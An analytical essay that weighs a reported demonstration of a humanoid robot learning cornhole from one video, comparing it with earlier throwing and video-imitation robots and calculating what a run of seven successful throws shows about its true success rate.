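For most early throwing robots, a person placed a ball or dart in the gripper the same way every time. The robot in *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019), a small industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper, instead picked toys, fake fruit and office supplies out of a cluttered bin by itself and threw them into 12 boxes beyond its reach. Each box had a 25 by 15 cm opening, about twice the area of a cornhole hole.

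The program always released the object at 45 degrees and at a fixed distance from the robot's base, which left the speed as the only number to choose. The ordinary formula for a flight under gravity gave a first estimate, *v̂*. A neural network then used a picture of the object, and the place where the gripper would hold it, to predict a correction *δ*:

*v* = *v̂* + *δ*

Even a miss supplied a training example. Suppose the robot throws a toy at 4.0 m/s and the toy lands 16 cm short of the target, at a spot for which the formula gives 3.8 m/s. The correction for reaching that spot with that toy, held that way, is then about 0.2 m/s, wherever the robot was aiming.

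The network trained on 15,000 real attempts, which would take about 25 hours at the finished robot's pace of about 600 grasps an hour. The boxes had no bottoms, so the robot could lift them and let the objects slide back into the bin. In 1,000 further attempts, 84.7% of throws with familiar objects and 82.3% with new ones landed in the right box. With the formula alone, the rates were 61.3% and 58.5%. Fifteen untrained people who stood in the robot's place averaged 80.1%, and their aim got worse after about 20 throws.

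Argon's reported procedure is similar, but it uses a simulation instead of the formula and a few real throws instead of 15,000. The difference in throws isn't a fair measure of learning speed, because TossingBot had to learn a correction for each of more than 80 objects and for every way of holding them, while also learning to pick them up. As far as press reports show, Apollo threw one kind of bag at one board, so it may have needed to correct only one or two numbers.

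Newer throwing robots often practice in simulation. In *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (2026), a controller trained entirely in simulation threw objects past three obstacles into a basket, with 20 real trials in each setting. It did better with larger baskets, which left more room for errors in locating the basket and timing the release. *FlipItRight* (2026) aims instead to land an object in a chosen position and reports a 90% success rate over 120 real trials.

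*Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026) reports both streaks and total attempts for a robot arm that juggled with people. The arm had four joints, and the eight people had never juggled with a robot before. With one ball, 87.2% of 320 catch-and-throw cycles succeeded. One person and the robot completed 40 cycles without a drop, while another person's longest run was six. The robot was the same in both cases, but a bad throw by the person also counted as a failure.

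### Racket sports and a toy basketball

A humanoid that plays table tennis has to react much faster than one that plays cornhole. In *HITTER* (2025), researchers threw 26 balls at a humanoid, which returned 24 of them. It also kept up a 106-shot rally with a person, and it could return a smash within 0.42 seconds of the opponent's hit. But a return only has to land on the other half of the table, which has more than 100 times the area of the hole in a cornhole board.

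Tennis has proved harder. In *ATHLETE* (2026), a paper from the same month as the cornhole demonstration, a humanoid hit 53 of 60 balls but got only 30 over the net. An external motion-capture system tracked the ball for it, whereas Apollo reportedly located the board with its own cameras.

*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a purpose-built, non-humanoid robot with eight joints that has beaten several professionals. Its racket reaches 22 m/s, more than twice the hand speed of a regulation cornhole throw. The engineers modelled how each joint responds to commands, including the delay, and put those models into the simulation where the controller trained. Di Palo also mentions this technique, called system identification, for Apollo. Ace's results suggest that it works at speeds well beyond those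 of a cornhole swing.

Google had also shown a robot with a ball before. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, and her team gave a two-armed robot called ALOHA a toy basketball and hoop and asked it for a "slam dunk", which it managed on its first try. Parada says the robot had never seen anything related to basketball. She presumably means in its robot training, because the underlying Gemini 2.0 model had almost certainly been trained on text about the game.

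A dunk doesn't require a throw, because the robot can carry the ball to the hoop and let go. If the ball then drops 5 cm, an unwanted sideways speed of 0.1 m/s moves it by 1 cm, whereas an error of 0.1 m/s in the release speed of an 8 m cornhole throw moves the bag by about 18 cm. For the dunk, a Gemini Robotics model fine-tuned on robot data turned the request directly into arm movements, without using a video of a person. This was good evidence that the model could connect an unfamiliar request with a suitable action, but it has little bearing on whether a robot can throw accurately.

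### From video to a humanoid's movements

In 2018, Peng and colleagues published SFV, which estimated a person's pose from an ordinary video and trained a simulated character to perform the same acrobatics. The work did not involve a real robot. Allshire, Choi and colleagues point out in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) that SFV also assumed a stationary camera and relied on people to set the scale by hand.

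Their own system, VideoMimic, brought the idea to a real humanoid and added the person's surroundings. Given a phone video of someone climbing stairs, for instance, it works roughly as follows:

1. It reconstructs the person and the stairs together, using the typical height of people to fix the scale.
2. It retargets the movement to the robot and turns the stairs into a solid surface in a physics simulator.
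3. A controller that has already trained on motion-capture recordings learns, by reinforcement learning, to follow the person's movement on that surface.
4. Further training removes the person's joint angles from the controller's inputs. In the end it needs only the robot's own motion sensors, a coarse map of the ground and a direction from a joystick.

In VideoMimic, Allshire and colleagues used 123 videos to train a single controller for a Unitree G1. The real robot climbed and descended stairs, crossed rough ground, and sat down on chairs and stood up again. When a foot slipped on the stairs, the robot recovered by hopping briefly on the other leg. The main text gives no success rate for the real robot. In its current form, VideoMimic could not have learned cornhole, because it treats everything in the scene as one rigid piece and its map has only one point every 10 cm.

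*HumanX* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for the video part of the cornhole demonstration. It uses one phone video per skill to teach a G1 robot to dribble, shoot and pass a basketball. HumanX maps the person's movement onto the robot with GMR, a program from Araújo and colleagues. In the resulting motion, the ball moves with the robot's palms until release. A physics simulator then calculates the ball's flight from a starting speed that the researchers set and then varied, so the release speed did not have to come from the video. A controller trains on the result in thousands of parallel simulations and then runs on the real robot without further practice.

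The real G1 completed 8 of 10 jump shots without dropping the ball or falling, which counted as success whether or not the ball went in. A simulated test measured aim by requiring the ball to land within 20 cm of the hoop's centre. The final controller did this in 87% of shots like the one in the video and 65% of varied ones. By comparison, the hole in a cornhole board has a radius of less than 8 cm. HumanX's closest real-world test of aim was passing to a person, which worked in 41 of 50 trials, but a person can move to catch a stray ball.

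Throwing seven bags through a hole therefore meets a stricter standard than HumanX's jump shots, although Google has documented its attempts less fully. HumanX also can't handle objects like the bag, because its simulation doesn't cover deformable ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues didn't use hands with separately moving fingers, but Apollo may have had them.

### One video and no practice

Two months before the cornhole demonstration, Skild AI presented S1, a robot-control model that doesn't need a simulation for each new task. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes how the model takes a video of a person doing a task as its prompt and then performs the task. Deepak Pathak, the company's chief executive, explained it the same way to Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*. The network isn't retrained for the new task. In one test, a person filmed themselves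 potting a plant, and the robot began the task on its own 11 minutes after the recording started.

Skild AI reports that S1 had a 66% success rate on tasks it had never trained on, compared with 9% for a version that received written instructions instead of a video. Both versions had trained on 100,000 hours of recordings. The 66% is an average over single steps, and a person intervened after failures so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If a task had ten steps, each with an independent two-in-three chance of success, the robot would finish fewer than 2% of its runs without help. Real steps are not independent and some are easy, so the true figure may be much higher, but the company does not report it in its post.

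Skild AI estimated that the single video helped as much as about 380 training demonstrations of the new task. Retraining on 2,000 demonstrations worked better, with a success rate of 86%.

S1 converts a video directly into movements, relying on what its network learned from 100,000 hours of recordings, while Argon used the video as the starting point for a program, which it tested in simulation and corrected after real throws. S1's method is quicker and can handle tasks lasting up to ten minutes, such as making pour-over coffee. In most steps of such a task, the robot can notice a mistake and try again. A throw doesn't allow that, so practice beforehand is worth the extra time.

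Skild AI itself turned to simulated self-play for soccer, a fast skill. Its *Physical Self-Play* (2026) gives another reason: a model trained on human data cannot become better than people.

### General-purpose models as robot engineers

In VideoMimic and HumanX, researchers designed the programs that built the simulations. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), published about a month before the cornhole demonstration, used a general-purpose model to design them instead. In the main experiments, the researchers used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as a coding agent that wrote programs, ran them and revised them based on the results.

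The researchers gave the agent a picture of a robot's workspace, a description of the objects in it and a library of ready-made 3D shapes. The agent used these to build a simulation. It then invented practice tasks, looked for ones the simulated robot failed, and improved its functions for seeing, grasping and moving until the robot succeeded.

After that, the agent had five trials per task on a real two-armed robot, about ten minutes in all. After each trial, it ran the same program in the simulation. If the simulated robot behaved differently from the real one, the agent adjusted the simulation until the two matched. It then wrote several possible fixes and tried them all in simulation before choosing one for the next real trial.

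In the final tests, the robot stowed four plates in 10 of 10 attempts, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and packed two objects in 8 of 10. On the same 30 tests, programs that the model wrote in one go, without practice, never succeeded. A method modelled on DrEureka, which goes straight from simulation to the real robot, succeeded twice, and one that adapted only through real trials succeeded three times. Combining simulated practice with a few real trials clearly worked better than either alone, and Argon is reported to have used the same combination for cornhole.

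SimEX also gives direct evidence that a model of this kind should write a program instead of steering the robot live. When the agent chose each small movement, the robot spent more than 50 times as long waiting for the model as moving, and it completed no task within the time allowed.

Hu and colleagues repeated one group of tasks in simulation with three other general-purpose models. Success rates ranged from 67% with GPT-5.5 to 85% with Fable 5.1, so this kind of engineering does not depend on one company's model.

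Work of this type has spread quickly. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (November 2026), an agent decides whether a task calls for a written control program, reinforcement learning or training on demonstrations. A review from the same month, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), finds that coding agents now work on every part of robot training. It also describes a failure relevant to cornhole, in which a system called HARBOR set up training in four simulators but struggled in one of them to find physical values that gave stable control. On real robots, controllers from that simulator succeeded in at most two of ten trials per task, while those from the other three succeeded in four to nine.

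### Which part is new?

The table sets Argon beside the systems that most resemble it.

| System | Input | Who built the simulation | Training needed | Real trials | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TossingBot, Zeng and colleagues | Pictures of the objects and a target position | None needed for the real robot | 15,000 real attempts | 1,000 test attempts | 84.7% of throws with familiar objects, 82.3% with new ones |
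| VideoMimic, Allshire and colleagues | 123 phone videos and motion-capture recordings | The researchers' program | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Not disclosed in the main text | Not disclosed in the main text |
| HumanX, Wang, Zhao and colleagues | One phone video per skill | The researchers' program | Reinforcement learning in simulation for each skill | 10 jump shots | 8 of 10 without a drop or fall; scoring didn't count |
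| S1, Skild AI | One video per task | None needed for a new task | 100,000 hours of recordings; none for a new task | Not disclosed | 66% of steps in new tasks, with human help after failures |
| SimEX, Hu and colleagues | A picture and a description in words | A general-purpose model, using supplied shapes | Repeated practice in simulation | 5 for practice and 10 for testing, per task | 26 of 30 |
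| Argon, Antipov and 何 | One video of a person | Argon | Practice in simulation; amount not disclosed | "A few" before the run; total not disclosed | 7 throws in a row |

SimEX weakens the argument that the cornhole demonstration was novel because a single general-purpose model did all the engineering. In SimEX, a general-purpose model had already built a simulation, practised in it and used a handful of real trials to correct its work. Hu and colleagues published first, though Google's researchers may have been working on cornhole at the same time. SimEX also lists what people supplied, including the 3D shapes, the basic robot commands and the resetting of the scene between trials, but no such list exists for cornhole.

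The demonstration was new in a narrower sense, because no other system in the table used a general-purpose model to get from a video of a person to real throws that had to hit a target. Argon apparently also tracked a person's swing in a video and fitted it to a robot's body, which HumanX needed a purpose-built program to do. The resulting throw was fast and aimed at a small target, which leaves less room for error than moving plates.

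A "general-purpose" model may still have been trained on robot data. According to Vedder, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on recordings of remotely controlled robots and first-person video, and the model can control robots in basic tasks without further training. If Argon was trained similarly, some of its skill with Apollo may have come from robot data.

HumanX and SimEX had each shown that about half of the process worked, so combining the halves was a fairly predictable technical step. If one model can now do work that used to require a specialist in each part, the saving in engineering labour would be a larger advance.

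## How much do seven successful throws in a row show?

The only public figure for how well Apollo throws is its run of seven successful throws. How much this shows depends on whether Google's team decided in advance to count those seven throws or noticed the run within a longer session.

### If the seven throws were a planned test

Suppose the team finished its corrections, announced that the next seven throws would count, and Apollo sank them all. If the robot's true success rate is *p*, and no throw affects the next, the chance of seven hits in a row is *p* multiplied by itself seven times. A robot that succeeds half the time would manage this in only one test out of 128. To find the lowest plausible success rate, statisticians usually look for the rate at which the result would happen 5% of the time:

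*p*⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65

If the robot's true success rate were below 65%, it would make all seven throws less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 65% the one-sided 95% lower bound, and the true rate is probably higher. The simplest estimate is seven out of seven, or 100%, which is surely too high. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which gives 8 out of 9, or 89%.

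The floor rises slowly as a perfect run gets longer. It takes 29 hits in a row to reach a floor of 90%, 59 to reach 95% and 299 to reach 99%.

With so few throws, how they were counted also matters. If the team started counting at the first bag that went in, that hit was certain to be in the run. Only the other six are then evidence, and the floor drops to 61%. If Apollo threw an eighth bag and missed, the record is seven out of eight and the floor is 53%.

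### If the run came from a longer session

A long session gives a robot many chances at a run of seven. A robot that succeeds on 70% of its throws has a 38% chance of at least one such run in 20 throws. The run can start on the first throw, with a probability of 0.7⁷, or 8.2%. It can also start on any throw from the second to the fourteenth, but only right after a miss, so each of these 13 starting points has a probability of 0.3 × 8.2%, or about 2.5%. These probabilities add up to 40%, but that total counts sessions with two separate runs twice, and correcting for this gives 38%.

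The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and for a session of 50 throws.

| True success rate | Seven hits in a planned test of seven | At least one run of seven in 20 throws | At least one run of seven in 50 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 6% | 17% |
| 60% | 3% | 17% | 43% |
| 70% | 8% | 38% | 76% |
| 80% | 21% | 68% | 96% |
| 90% | 48% | 93% | over 99% |

If the seven throws were the longest streak in a 20-throw session, the lower bound on the robot's success rate drops from 65% to about 49%. For a 50-throw session, it is about 41%.

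The team could also have kept filming until the robot made seven in a row. A robot with a 70% success rate needs 37 throws on average to do that, which takes a little more than half an hour at one throw a minute. At 50%, the average is 254 throws, or more than four hours.

Even if the seven throws were selected from a longer session, skill is the more likely explanation unless that session was very long. In a planned test of seven throws, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds on all seven about 60 times as often as one that succeeds half the time. It produces a run of seven 16 times as often in a session of 20 throws, and six times as often in a session of 50.

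### What the seven throws have in common

These calculations assume the throws are independent, which is doubtful for a robot. If Argon had corrected the consistent error and the remaining scatter was small, nearly every throw from that spot would go in. The seven throws are therefore reasonable evidence that Apollo could repeat one throw.

The seven throws give much less evidence about whether Argon can teach a throw to a new target. If the board stayed in place, they all tested the same set-up and count as one success in one attempt. That shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate for new set-ups is at least 5%. The team may also have tried several tasks and filmed one that worked. If Argon's method worked for only one new skill in five, a team that tried five skills would still have a 67% chance of at least one success.

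How much the run shows could depend heavily on the distance. Suppose that a bag goes in if its centre comes within 7.5 cm of the centre of the hole, and that the scatter of the throws grows in proportion to the distance. A robot that sinks 65% of its throws from 8 m would then sink more than 98% from 4 m. It would make seven in a row about 5% of the time from 8 m and about 90% of the time from 4 m.

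None of this matters much to the more modest claim that the whole process can work, because one session is enough to show that. A robot that hit the hole by luck one time in ten would make all seven throws only once in ten million sets of seven, so the movement must have been well matched to the target. If Google's account is accurate, a general-purpose model got from a video to working throws at least once, and no number of earlier misses would change that. Undisclosed help from people would weaken the claim, because the model would not have done all the work itself.

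*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report on Gemini Robotics 2.5 by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes how Google also uses Argon to analyze videos of failed robot tasks, suggest causes, and test improvements in simulation and on real robots. This suggests the cornhole method was more than a one-off demonstration, but the report doesn't give a separate figure for how often Argon's suggestions work.

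### What Google has not disclosed

Several missing facts would change the assessment:

- the total number of throws, across all sessions
- the misses before the run, and the result of the throw after it
- the distance, and whether the bags dropped straight in or slid up the board
- whether anyone moved the board between throws
- the computing cost
- the time people spent on preparation, supervision and repairs

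The board stayed in the same place, so Apollo only had to repeat the same throw. Moving the board between throws would have made the result much more impressive, because Apollo would have had to measure each new position and adjust its swing.

Antipov raised the main objections within days of the demonstration. He points out that the record of attempts is missing, that no one outside Google has confirmed the result, and that Google did not show how well the learned skills work when conditions change. Di Palo says the robot made a few real throws before the run, but this answers only a small part of these objections.

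Viewers had made similar complaints about Google's robot videos in the summer. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), written for eesel, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, collected reactions to that model's launch. One Reddit user asked for long continuous shots, saying that five-second clips make the technology look more advanced than it is. On Hacker News, a commenter who works on such models complained that most tests rely on a few demonstrations and that companies use their own benchmarks. An uncut recording of the whole cornhole session would address the complaint about short clips, but not the one about testing.

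The amount of human help matters because people are good at making up for a model's mistakes. In a Google comparison that Utomo reproduces, the planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 60% when it directed a robot-control model and 74% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely. In the cornhole test, someone who straightened a bag in Apollo's hand or reworded a prompt could have made a similar difference.

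### Hours instead of weeks

何 claims that a robot can learn a complex skill in hours, whereas building a simulation by hand took weeks, but doesn't say when either period starts or ends. The hours might start when Argon received the video, or months earlier, when engineers began writing the software that connected Argon to Apollo. They might end with the first hit or the seventh.

"Weeks" is also a high estimate for cornhole. An engineer might well need that long to simulate a new robot handling soft objects. A cornhole simulation needs a sloping board with a hole, a bag in free flight and a model of the robot, and Google's public library already had a model of the first Apollo. An experienced engineer could plausibly build a rough version in a day or two, though tuning it to the real arm would take longer.

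Other Google projects show that training time depends heavily on how reliable the robot has to be. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a model that runs on the robot itself, adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. But Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, quoted by 智东西, says the model needed a few weeks of further training when Apollo 2 went to work at Mercedes-Benz. Those weeks produced a robot that could do a factory job fairly reliably, which is a higher standard than getting a model to work on an unfamiliar robot. The cornhole run falls somewhere between those two standards.

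Computing was probably a small part of the cost. At Argon's opening price, a session that read 20 million tokens and wrote one million would have cost an outside developer $50. An engineer's time costs far more, so the saving depends mainly on how many hours people still had to work. Antipov expects such automation to help most where conditions keep changing, such as in warehouses. This forecast is plausible, but testing it would require timing both methods on the same job.

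### What repeated trials add

In July, Google released a chart with Gemini Robotics 2 that gives success rates for the same kind of robot on 11 other tasks. Utomo copied out the figures. The last column below adds the chance that a robot with each success rate would succeed seven times in a row.

| Robot | Task | Success rate | Chance of seven in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% | 15% |
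| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% | 7% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% | 0.4% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% | 56% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% | 0.3% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% | 0.2% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% | 0.08% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% | 0.03% |
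| Franka Duo, gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% | 46% |
| Franka Duo, gripper | Sort assorted tools | 78.9% | 19% |
| Franka Duo, gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% | 12% |

A single success can be misleading. Parada presented sealing the ziplock bag as something the model could do, but it failed three times out of five. A team that films three attempts at a task with a 40% success rate has a 78% chance of getting at least one good clip. Seven hits in a row are much better evidence than one clip, since a robot with a 40% success rate would need about 1,000 throws on average to produce such a run.

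The rates also reveal weaknesses that a highlight video would hide. The same hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Utomo points out that screwing a bulb in requires the robot to hold it straight while turning it. The average across the five SharpaWave tasks was 49%, which doesn't show this difference. Apollo might likewise throw very well from one distance and badly from another.

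All five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task. If so, the plausible range for the true success rate is about 74% to 99% for unscrewing a bulb and 18% to 57% for screwing one in. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is almost certainly real. The gap between tying a rubbish bag (44%) and using a dustpan (32%) could easily be due to chance.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 did better in November. 智东西 reports that its success rate at serving pastries with tongs was 100%, up from 5% for the earlier model. The rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, from 0% to 70% for untying a bow, from 0% to 62% for hanging up a cardigan, and from 0% to 40% for folding trousers. Google tested more than 200 tasks and reported average gains of 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. The mug's rise from 29% to 75%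 is a gain of 159%, so these examples are probably among the tasks that improved most. Google DeepMind's product page for the model advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a 40% success rate at folding trousers.

Even carefully measured success rates depend on the test set-up. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 had a 32% success rate with the dustpan. In November, the earlier model used for comparison scored 0% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan, and version 2.5 scored 52%. Google may have used a different earlier model, another robot or stricter rules in November, which could explain the difference between 32% and 0%.

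The figure closest to practical work comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk containers and put them into trays in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure made headlines, including Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), but 凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the speed of the line. The floor would be 82% if Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and 94% if it succeeded in 480 of 500.

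The meaning of the 96% also depends on what Google counted as one success. If it applies to each bracket and a tray holds ten, the robot would fill only about two trays in three without a mistake. Still, Apollo 2 did this work on a real production line, and Cardenas says performance dropped little after the move there. The cornhole demonstration provides no comparable evidence of how well the robot would perform in new surroundings.

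### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would set the number of throws and define a hit in advance. Outside observers would choose ten board positions at random, between 4 and 9 m away, and reveal each one only when Apollo was ready. At each position, Argon would get five practice throws to make corrections, then ten that counted. A bag that slipped out of the hand would count as a miss.

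That makes 150 throws, which would take two and a half hours at one throw a minute and is far fewer than the 1,000 test attempts Zeng and colleagues made with TossingBot. If 90 of the 100 counted throws went in, the floor on the success rate would be about 84%, assuming the throws were independent. Throws from the same position share some errors, so the observers should also report the results for each position. If Apollo made at least eight out of ten throws at each of the ten positions, the floor on the share of new positions where it would do as well would be 74%, compared with 5% if it had been tested at only one.

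The observers could then swap the bag for a lighter one, and later for a ball or a ring. The lighter bag would show whether Argon can correct for a change in how the bag flies, and a ring would probably need a different grip and swing. Repeating the test on a robot with shorter arms and a simpler hand would show how much of the method depends on software written for Apollo. To judge whether Argon can learn new skills in general, the observers would have to choose the games themselves and report every failure.

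Some runs should leave out the video, and others should leave out the simulation. If leaving out the simulation didn't increase the number of practice throws Argon needed, the simulation was unnecessary for this task.

Throughout, the observers would film without cuts, save the prompts, programs and commands, and log every time a person touched the robot or edited the code. To test the claim about hours and weeks, they could give the same games to experienced engineers working without Argon, and time both Argon and the engineers from when the video arrived until the robot reached the same success rate.
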